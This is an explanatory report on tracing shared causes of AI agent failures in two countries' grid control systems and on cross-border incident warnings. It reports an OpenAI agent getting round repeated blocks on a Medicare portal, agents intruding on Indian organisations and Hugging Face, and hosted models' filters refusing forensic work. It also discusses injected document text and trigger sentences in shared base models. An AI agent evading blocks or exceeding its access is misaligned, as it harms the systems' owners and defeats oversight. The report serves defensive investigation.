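The visitor records show a second possible route. Both countries use chips from the same maker, and one of its engineers serviced both data centres in the same month with the same laptop. The contracts hadn't shown this, so B's operator changes the "supplier's staff" entry on the dependency list from "unrelated" to "related". The engineer took the laptop to B first and then to A, so it could have carried something from B to A, but it couldn't have brought A's problem to B on that trip.

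B's operator also still needs A's contractor to name the model that wrote A's practice work orders.

Closing these routes would protect B now, but other countries in the region may exchange documents in the same way. Suppose the region has ten countries, six of which use models that the same text could influence, and R is 1.2 as in the earlier example. If only B switched to a model that the text couldn't influence, the susceptible share would fall from 60% to 50% and R to 1.0. If all ten countries improved their checks enough to cut the chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.4, R would fall to 0.96 without any country needing a new model.

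Software can do some of this checking. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a test in which a classifier screened text before it entered an assistant's memory. The classifier caught every affected entry but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. A and B could also replace the free text in their cross-border plans with a form that has fixed fields for the line number, date and status, which would leave much less room for instructions to an agent. The status could still be wrong, so B's agent should check the status against B's own switching records before approving any work.

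## Deciding whether separate incidents have one cause

After A's warning, B's staff search their agent's past decisions and find one that looks similar. Less than a day after A's agent approved its first unsafe order, B's agent approved work on a line that B's switching records listed as live. Nobody noticed at the time because the crew had called off the job for other reasons. B's operator now has to decide whether the same fault caused both approvals.

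### Preserving the evidence

Before anyone restarts, repairs or updates either agent, the investigators should copy it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what developers and operators should keep. For a grid agent, that would include:

- the exact weights, software and settings, including the random seed and the temperature (which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token)
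- the full inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, including standing instructions, retrieved documents and any reasoning the model wrote down
- the state of each tool before, during and after the incident, such as the switching record as the agent read it, which someone may have changed since
- a log of recent changes to the model, the instructions and the software

The investigators should also keep the last working version for comparison, and a record of what else the inference engine was processing at the time, because this can affect its answers.

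Old logs may already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, for example, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If A and B exchange one disk a month, a site with that policy could delete its evidence before the other country's warning arrives.

### A first estimate from the dates

While the copying goes on, B's operator can make a rough estimate from the dates alone, using Bayes' rule:

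new odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence with a common cause ÷ chance of the evidence without one)

Suppose sites A and B each have a minor incident about once a year, at a random time. The chance that B's incident falls within a day before or after A's by coincidence is 2 ÷ 365, or about 0.0055. Suppose also that a common cause would bring the incidents this close together half the time. The timing is then 0.5 ÷ 0.0055, or about 91, times as likely with a common cause as without one. If the prior odds of a common cause were 1 to 20, they become 91 to 20, or about 4.6 to 1, a probability of 82%.

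The earlier range for β was 5% to 40%, where β is the share of A's failures that came from causes that would also hit B within the year. Starting odds of 1 to 20 are close to the low end of that range. Starting from 40% would give final odds of about 61 to 1.

The assumption about timing matters just as much. "Half the time" might be right for a faulty update or an expired certificate. A flaw in the base weights that is triggered only by an unusual work order could easily cause incidents months apart in the two countries, and might cause them within a day of each other only 2% of the time. The same evidence would then give odds of about 1 to 5. For such a flaw, a gap of several months between the incidents would also be only weak evidence against a common cause.

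A bigger problem with the 4.6 to 1 ratio is that B's staff found their incident because they were looking for one. The rate of one a year counts only what people notice in ordinary work, and a thorough search of old orders will turn up more. Similarly, if newspapers in B report A's failure, B's crews may start reporting odd approvals they would have ignored a week earlier, so reports can rise without any increase in failures. A shared event such as a storm can also cause more real incidents in both countries, even if their agents have unrelated weaknesses.

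| Situation in B | Incidents found, as a yearly rate | Chance of a coincidence within a day | Odds of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1 | 0.55% | 4.6 to 1 |
| Storm over both countries | 5 | 2.7% | About even |
| Staff searching old orders, or crews alerted by the news | 20 | 10% | About 1 to 4 |

The higher rates are invented, but B's staff can measure the actual rate by searching a few earlier months just as thoroughly. If they find a couple of unsafe approvals in every month, the match with A is little evidence of a shared cause. If they find none in a whole year, the first estimate is about right. They should also date each incident by when the agent made the decision, because the report date may only show when people started paying attention.

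Monitoring more sites turns up more coincidences. Twenty sites form 190 pairs, so if each site has one incident a year, about one pair of incidents a year will fall within a day of each other by chance.

### What each mistake costs

A false link means treating separate faults as one. B might take a sound agent out of service or pay for a new model it didn't need. A's engineers might spend weeks examining the shared base model while A's agent kept approving unsafe orders because of a mistake in A's own settings. After a few false alarms, other countries may stop acting on warnings.

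If investigators miss the link, they treat one fault as several. Each country repairs only what it can see, B's agent may fail again, and other countries with the same fault get no warning. Something like this happened for a few days in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by AI agents but said the company didn't know which model ran them. According to OpenAI, its security team found the unusual activity internally, and Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack when the two teams made contact.

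When an agent can send a crew to a live line, missing a common cause is usually worse than wrongly inferring one. If missing it would do ten times as much harm, a precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of a common cause is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Odds of 1 to 4, which equal a probability of 20%, are therefore high enough. A permanent change, such as replacing the model, does more harm than a precaution if the incidents are unrelated, so it needs better evidence.

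### Comparing manifests and replaying the incident

A manifest lists the exact version of every component in a deployment. The investigators need manifests that describe each system at the time of its unsafe approval, since later patches may have changed it. They can compare A's manifest with one from the last month A worked correctly to see what changed, and with B's to see what the two systems had in common. A component that had just changed and was also in both systems is a strong candidate for the cause, but a fault that has been dormant for months, like Ericsson's expired certificate, will show up only in the comparison with B.

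The next step is to replay the recorded incident on a copy of the system to see whether the failure recurs. One way is to play back the stored responses from the model and its tools. *Chronicle* (2026) did this with six recorded failures and reproduced each one identically 20 times without calling a model. Playback can show whether the surrounding software mishandled the model's answer, but not why the model gave that answer.

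To find that out, the investigators have to rerun the model, and it may behave differently. *Chronicle* gives several reasons, including variation in the model's output and changes in the records that its tools read. The investigators can restore the old records, but a model hosted by someone else may also have changed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. This is less of a problem for A and B, because they hold their own weights.

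### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always chooses the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

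The variation starts with rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes to 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1 when adding it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes to 0.1, so the order of the additions affects the result. An inference engine handles several requests together in a batch, and the software on the chip chooses the order that runs fastest for that batch size. One request's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests arrived at the same moment. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change.

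*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips a model runs on can also noticeably alter its responses, especially if the model writes out long chains of reasoning.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant kernels (small programs that run on the chip) so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed a job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

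The inference engines vLLM and SGLang now offer modes based on this idea, but how well they work depends on the model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of each engine. With a Llama model, three of the four reproduced the model's raw numerical outputs exactly in every comparison. With a Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. A small numerical mismatch won't always change the words, but an investigator can't assume from a mode's name that it reproduces outputs exactly. The researchers' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

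Another remedy is to keep the batch the same size by filling its empty places with dummy entries. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately, then uses this method while the model generates its answer. The system handled 15% to 324% more work than the rewritten kernels. Its guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware, kernel versions or number formats, so replaying A's incident on B's machines could still give a different result.

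These remedies work best if they were already running at the time of the incident. Switching one on afterwards makes the replay repeatable but changes the order of the additions, so the replay may not give the answer the agent gave that day. *LLM-42* (2026) found that engineers mostly used such modes for debugging and verification because they slowed down busy services. An agent that schedules grid maintenance probably handles few enough requests to keep such a mode on all the time.

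Investigators who can't replay an incident exactly can still measure how often the failure happens by rerunning the agent many times. If an agent approves an unsafe order in 5% of runs, a single run will usually miss the problem, but 59 runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

### Exchanging one layer at a time

Once the failure recurs often enough to count, the investigators can look for its source. They copy the failing system, replace one layer with its counterpart from a working system, and run the same order again.

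Testing a suspected cause also requires a control, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes one. The researchers gave AI models records of failed runs by agents in a simulated retailer's back office, and each model proposed replacing one of the agent's actions. They then restored the system to the moment before that action, let the agent continue five times from the new action and five times from the original, and counted only the difference in success rates. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on average, but 5 of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. The failures had all recurred reliably, so intermittent ones would probably be harder to diagnose.

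For A and B, the control is to run the unchanged copy as many times as each altered one. Each country can do this with its own copy and exchange only the counts. These invented results show how many times each copy approved the same unsafe order in 50 runs:

| Change to the copy | A's copy | B's copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 22 |
| Earlier version of the protocol library | 30 | 23 |
| The other country's inference engine | 29 | 24 |
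| Cross-border plan removed | 32 | 21 |
| Supplier's equipment notice removed | 1 | 0 |
| Model with a different base | 2 | 1 |

Chance alone would produce differences of a few runs, so the library, the engine and the plan don't seem to matter. Removing the notice stopped nearly all the unsafe approvals, and so did changing the model. The failure apparently requires both the notice and a flaw in the two models that the notice triggers.

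Stopping a failure doesn't prove that the investigators have found its cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge about their own repairs. So the investigators should also add the notice to a copy of A's system from before the failures and check whether it starts to approve unsafe orders. They can then repeat the earlier fault test, running the base model and several unrelated models with and without the notice. If most of the unrelated models also fail, the problem is probably the notice and not the shared base.

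If swapping one layer at a time never stops the failure, there may be two faults, each enough to cause it. The investigators then have to swap layers in pairs, which takes 15 tests for six layers.

The same method works within a layer. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic investigated complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers removed lines from the agent's standing instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew an instruction that limited the length of answers.

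### Testing a third deployment

The explanation so far fits the incidents that suggested it, but that is a weak test. A stronger test is to predict what will happen in a third deployment that shares the suspected layer with A and B but as little else as possible.

Suppose country C runs another derivative of the same base model, with its own inference engine and agent software. The investigators predict that a copy of C's agent will approve the unsafe order if the notice is in its search index and reject it otherwise. They also predict that an agent in country D, which uses an unrelated base model, will reject the order either way. They write down both predictions before running the tests, which use copies that aren't connected to a real grid.

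If C's agent has a 70% chance of failing this way when there is a shared flaw and a 5% chance when there isn't, a failure is 14 times as likely with the flaw. A failure alone would raise the odds of a shared flaw from 1:4 to 3.5:1. A pass would cut them only to about a third of their starting value, because C's own training may have removed the flaw.

### When one fault looks like several

A and B were lucky that their incidents looked alike. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that models can succeed at a task in English and fail at it in other languages. A flaw that makes A's agent approve unsafe work might therefore make B's agent reject safe work, or leave a field blank. If investigators match incidents only by their symptoms, they may miss a shared cause. They can check for one by translating A's failing order into B's language and B's into A's, then running both orders in both languages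 on each model.

The agents' own explanations don't settle the question either. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer. If A's agent wrote that it approved an order because the crew had confirmed that the line was dead, the investigators can test this by removing the crew's message and rerunning the order. If the agent still approves it, the message wasn't the reason. Asking the agent afterwards is even less useful, since it may generate a plausible explanation from the log.

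Sometimes the record that would explain an agent's actions is missing. One of the Claude Code bugs in 2026 affected sessions resumed after more than an hour idle. It repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent kept working without a full record of why it had taken its previous steps.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models saw the quality of answers fall, and the company eventually found three separate causes. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes in unusual detail how hard such faults are to tell apart. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and customers can reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's or Google's.

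| Bug | Where it appeared | Symptoms | Introduced | First fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to servers meant for very long prompts | Sonnet 4 on all three services | Worse answers | 5 August | 4 September |
| Wrong setting in the software that generates tokens | TPU servers of Anthropic's own service | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
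| Fault in the compiler, which turns code into chip instructions | TPU servers of Anthropic's own service | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates) | 4 September |

The routing bug at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A user's requests were likely to keep going to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

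The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools. A workaround for a different problem had hidden the bug since December 2024, until the engineers removed it because they thought they no longer needed it. They confirmed the bug in one model, Haiku 3.5, and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

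Diagnosis took more than five weeks. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 12 September, it announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had identified the causes and put a fix in place for each. Amazon's service was the last to receive the routing fix, on 18 September.

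Anthropic's tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. The rules protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. A and B could face a similar restriction, because work orders may contain crew members' names or secret details of the grid. They can partly get around it by exchanging invented orders that cause the same failure, without waiting for permission to send the real ones abroad.

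Anthropic's account includes both errors, missing a real link and seeing one problem where there were several. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't connect them with that day's change to the traffic. The symptoms of three unrelated bugs also blended into what looked like one general decline. Separate problems blended together again with Claude Code in 2026, when three changes affected different users at different times. Two unrelated experiments made one of the Claude Code bugs harder to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to confirm its cause.

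The same weights produced stray characters on one company's TPU servers but not on the Amazon and Google services, so the weights are unlikely to be the cause. A and B can look for similar comparisons that already exist before they start exchanging layers.

Anthropic could collect complaints from millions of users in one place, but an air-gapped site sends out no telemetry (automatic reports on how a system is running), so an investigator in B can't see whether A's error rate rises or whether it falls after a fix. Thapa and colleagues list incomplete monitoring as a common constraint on critical infrastructure even without an air gap. The clocks on isolated computers may also disagree. A clock that drifts by one second a day will be off by about six minutes after a year. That hardly matters for judging whether two incidents happened within a day of each other, but it could make events only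 minutes apart appear in the wrong order.

### Models that refuse to examine an attack

If an attacker may have caused the incidents, investigators will have a lot of text to read. The attack on Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and identify stolen passwords and keys, and says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models through their developers' online services. The investigation required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, so the attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company.

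Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) covered the refusals, but their reports rely on Hugging Face's account, which doesn't name the models that refused. The company is also the main distributor of open models, so the story suits its business. Even so, it said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised choosing and checking a capable local model before an incident.

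A and B need a local model anyway, because their air gaps rule out online services. They should avoid one built from the same base model as their agents, since it could misread the equipment notice in the same way and find nothing wrong. B's operator can test a candidate by giving it A's three unsafe orders, the notice and the switching records, and asking whether the lines were safe to work on. The candidate should have no access to other systems while it reads the logs, because text in them could influence it too.

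## Exchanging warnings and evidence between countries

B's staff searched their agent's old decisions only because A had warned them, and few rules would have required A to give that warning. Most reporting rules require a company to notify the authorities of one country. Cross-border arrangements are voluntary or unfinished.

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider tells the authority of the member state where the incident happened | Law, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
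| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The model's developer tells the EU's AI Office | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
| India's cyber-incident directions | The affected organisation tells CERT-In within six hours of noticing | In force since 2022 |
| US practices for AI agents | The developer tells affected parties and two federal centres | Voluntary, October 2026 |
| OECD reporting framework | Anyone who records incidents can use the same fields | A common format, with no duty to report |
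| Industry mechanism for rogue agents | Technology organisations report to a shared system | Proposed in August 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | One government tells the other | Agreed in September 2026 |

### Would any of these have reached B?

Suppose A is in the European Union. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an AI system malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has to report the incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

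This duty covers high-risk systems, which probably include an agent that checks safety on a power grid. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems of that kind, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. Even once the rules apply, A's three approvals wouldn't fall under the duty if no crew was hurt. If they did, the national authority would inform the European Commission, but nobody would have to tell a foreign operator whose model is built on the same base model.

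The duty on general-purpose models already applies, but it covers only models that pose systemic risk, and A's open base model is probably too small to count as one. The Act also exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The document uses "super intelligence" (SI) for what most people call AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, this is because an executive order told federal agencies to use the term.

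The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator set on their task or the controls that keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

A's failure fits this definition badly because A's agent was supposed to approve or reject work orders and did so, but wrongly. The fit would be even worse if somebody had planted the fault in the base model, since NIST, NSA and CISA treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed. A and B would therefore need their own broader definition that covers wrong decisions as well as agents that exceed their authority.

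The practices on reporting are more useful. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, give their investigators timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the other companies in the supply chain. B isn't an affected party yet, but A's contractor could tell the base model's developer, who could publish a notice that B would see.

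The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Shared criteria make reports from different countries comparable, which helps with statistics more than with urgent warnings. The OECD also distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that the OECD's public monitor collects cases from the news and so captures only some of them. It would probably miss a failure inside an air-gapped control room.

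In August 2026, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared mechanism for tracking and reporting rogue agents, according to the newsletter AI Central. If the mechanism covers only agents that attack other systems, it would miss A's failure for the same reason the American definition does.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for "SI incidents" and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but used the terms "AI incidents" and "AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports.

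Progress since then has been modest. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu asking whether the agreement defines an incident and who staffs each end of the channel.

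The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

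A hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack.

The governments also need information to share over a hotline, and Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in the US and China don't currently supply it. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. China has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. The channel also includes only the US and China, so it can't help A and B unless they are those two countries.

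### Learning about an incident from a foreign company

In two cases from 2026, the evidence of an intrusion by agents was abroad, and the affected country depended on a foreign company to tell it. Neither case involved a fault shared between deployments.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

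OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, 84 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and the blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, give enough dates to see where the time went:

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to mid-August | About 8 weeks | Nobody seems to have noticed the intrusion |
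| Mid-August to 10 September | About 4 weeks | OpenAI knew but was still investigating |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | The email reached a public inbox that staff checked once a day; the agency then told Australia's cyber-intelligence service |
| 15 to 22 September | 7 days | The agency had not yet asked OpenAI for details |

A rule requiring OpenAI to report the intrusion within a day of finding it would have saved about four weeks, but it wouldn't have shortened the first eight. Australia could have saved most of the last 12 days by giving companies a staffed contact point instead of a public inbox, which a minister admitted also attracted hoaxes.

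Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and that it accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early report can help even though it may be wrong, because the recipient can start searching its own logs before anyone knows the cause, and some of those logs may be gone a month later.

India learned in the same way about the agents that had used exposed credentials to get into Indian organisations. The victims hadn't noticed, and an advisory of 15 October on CERT-In's *Advisories* page says the AI companies disclosed every case. *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*, in The Indian Express, reports that an Indian official later said the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports CERT-In's preliminary view that the damage was limited because the developers had raised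 the alarm in time.

India's six-hour reporting deadline couldn't have helped here, because it starts when the affected organisation notices an incident. CERT-In repeated the deadline in auditing guidelines for AI systems in November, but Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* explains that the guidelines legally bind only CERT-In's approved auditors. An opinion article in The New Indian Express recommends extending the reporting duty to any company whose model reaches an outside system.

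That would be a sensible rule for intrusions, but a shared fault may involve no contact with B's system for anyone to report. The model's developer may not know that B uses its weights, since anyone can download an open model. The duty would have to cover A as well, because A has seen the failure and B hasn't.

### Why governments withhold evidence

Governments may not want to admit that a system exists. If A's agent served a military base, a warning about its failures would reveal to B something about how the base operates. A's contractor may also object, because a useful report could reveal how it trained its model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that knowledge of risks tends to stay with the companies in a supply chain, probably because of commercial confidentiality. A's government might therefore lack the evidence that B needs.

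Legal liability is another deterrent. A written warning shows that the sender knew about a danger, and an injured worker's lawyer or the contractor's other customers could use it in court.

A list of components also shows which foreign suppliers a country depends on. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that most countries seek sovereign AI because they fear dependence, and that dangers shared across borders have rarely been central to their debates. A government that built its own system to escape foreign pressure will hesitate to tell other governments which suppliers could still be used to pressure it.

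The best argument for secrecy is that a warning can put more people in danger. Suppose A's engineers find a sentence that makes the agent approve unsafe work. Anyone who learns it can use it against every country with the same base model. Air-gapped sites may need a month or more to install a fix, so the sentence has to stay secret until the slowest site has finished. If A tells nine governments and each has a 3% chance of leaking it before then, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24%. One of the nine governments might also use the sentence against another country.

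This is a strong argument against sending the trigger sentence, but a much weaker one against saying that the agent approved work on live lines. An attacker would learn from that where to look, which is a risk, particularly since anyone can run tests on an open base model. However, B could have a person check every order without learning the trigger. A can share the trigger later, once B has a fix or needs it to confirm the cause.

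### How aviation shares an investigation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets international standards for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation and must notify, as quickly as possible, the countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured it. Each can appoint a representative, who may examine the wreckage and see all relevant evidence. The investigation aims to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for people to share what they know.

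The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes tested this system on a fault present in every plane of the type. A control function called MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly after a wrong reading from a single sensor. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia led the investigation, and the United States joined because the plane was designed there. Nine days after the crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to add instructions for handling this fault to their flight manuals.

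The evidence was shared quickly, and the warning went to airlines around the world. But the order didn't name MCAS, and it relied on pilots to recognise the failure and respond correctly within a short time. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day, and the United States did so two days after China.

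The state of design had the most technical knowledge, but its regulator had certified the plane and its largest exporter had built it. B's operator should therefore listen to the base model's developer without letting it decide whether B's agent stays in service. The crashes also show that an interim measure shouldn't depend on somebody spotting the fault in time. Requiring a person to check the switching record before every job is therefore a stronger measure than telling crews to watch for odd approvals.

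Applying Annex 13 to AI would be difficult because a model can have several designers. A's model has a base developer and a contractor, while B's has the same base developer, a consortium and a grid operator. It would also be difficult because nobody keeps a complete register of the models built on an open base, whereas aviation authorities can identify every plane of a type from national registers.

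### What the nuclear convention requires

Sweden detected fallout from the Chernobyl reactor before the Soviet Union told anyone abroad about the accident of 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if a release of radioactive material may cross a border and affect their safety. The country first reports the nature, time and place of the accident, then sends further details as they become available, including the assumed cause and any protective measures. Each country also names a contact point, and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps one available around the clock.

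Under the convention, countries don't have to wait for a confirmed cause before giving notice, and A and B could copy that rule. They would have to change what triggers the duty to notify, because the convention deals with material that crosses a border, whereas a shared fault already exists in both countries. If a reactor in A broke down because of a design flaw but released nothing, the convention wouldn't require A to tell B, even if B had the same reactor. Countries exchange such lessons through a separate, voluntary reporting system.

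A warning about a shared fault does little good if the recipient is free not to act on it. At Chernobyl, inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Engineers had seen this design flaw during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the designers informed other plants, but nobody had made the planned changes at Chernobyl by 1986.

Sweden could detect fallout from Chernobyl with its own radiation monitors. If country A keeps quiet about a fault in an AI model it shares with country B, no comparable signal crosses the border for B to measure.

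### The smallest useful warning

A's first message to B needs only four fields. It could look like this:

| Field | A's first message | What B can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Component fingerprints | Hashes of the base weights, the protocol library and the latest update package | Check which of them B has |
| Trigger type | Unknown; possibly a recent document | Hold back new documents |
| Observed behaviour | Approved three orders in one week on lines that the switching records listed as live; no error message | Search past decisions for the same mistake |
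| Interim measure | A person checks the switching record before any crew starts work | Do the same that day |

Country A should send the hash of the original base model, because the hash of its own fine-tuned weights would not match anything in country B. For the trigger, A only needs to give a type from a short list: date, update, document, operating condition or unknown. B then knows where to look, and an attacker doesn't get the exact text.

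The message leaves out the cause, the contractor's name, the location and the number of sites. Eurasia Review proposes a longer record that also covers the agent's assignment and tools, how the operator contained the incident and the conditions for restarting the agent. Those fields belong in a later report, because the warning could take weeks if A had to fill them in first.

Country A doesn't need to be confident that country B has the fault before warning B, since a precaution can be worthwhile even when a common cause is unlikely. If the problem turns out to be A's own settings, A has to send a correction. Otherwise, B will keep a person checking every order unnecessarily and may take the next warning less seriously.

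The two countries should agree on a telephone number before anything goes wrong, because B's duty officer can still answer a phone despite the air gap.

### Comparing components without revealing the lists

A and B compared their dependency lists openly. Countries that trust each other less can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the others. Exchanging hashes of the entries wouldn't keep the lists private, because most components are public. B could hash thousands of them and see which appear on A's list.

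One common version works like this:

1. Both countries use the same public rule to turn each entry's hash into a number. They also agree on a large prime number, and each chooses a secret number.
2. A raises each of its numbers to the power of its secret, divides by the prime and sends B only the remainders.
3. B does the same to those remainders with its own secret and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own entries, scrambled with B's secret alone and shuffled.
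4. A applies its secret to B's entries and looks for matches with the numbers that B returned. The order in which the two secrets are applied makes no difference, so an entry on both lists gives the same result.

In a small example, the prime is 23, A's secret is 3, B's secret is 5, and the protocol library becomes the number 4. A sends the remainder when 4³ is divided by 23, which is 18, and B returns the remainder of 18⁵, which is 3. B also sends the remainder of 4⁵, which is 12, and A computes the remainder of 12³, which is also 3. The results match, so both countries have the library. A component that only B has might become 9, which would end up as 6. Anyone could find secrets this small by trial and error, so real systems use numbers large enough to make that impractical.

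A learns which of its entries are also on B's list, and how long that list is. The countries can then swap roles so that B learns the matches too. They exchange only one file in each direction per run, and staff can do this on a laptop outside the air gap.

The method finds only exact matches, which is a serious drawback for AI. On A's and B's lists, it would find the protocol library and the public test set. It would miss the chip drivers, because the versions differ. It would also miss the code that B's inference engine copied from A's, unless both lists included hashes of individual source files and nobody had edited the copied files. The two models' weights are different files, so the method would find their common base only if both countries had recorded its hash as an ancestor.

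Neither country can tell whether the other's list is honest. B could add popular models it doesn't use to find out whether A uses them. A would notice if B submitted hundreds of thousands of entries, but might not notice a few hundred well-chosen ones. An inspector whom both countries trust could check each list against the running system beforehand.

Even an honest match can be sensitive, because B learns of a component that an attacker could exploit in A. Some versions of the method reveal only the number of matches, which would be enough for A and B to decide whether to talk further, but not to find a fault.

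The method can't detect overlaps that nobody listed, such as undisclosed training data or an engineer who worked in both countries. If it finds no matches for a layer, B's operator should mark that layer "unknown" rather than "unrelated".

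## Stopping the fault and choosing a backup that does not share it

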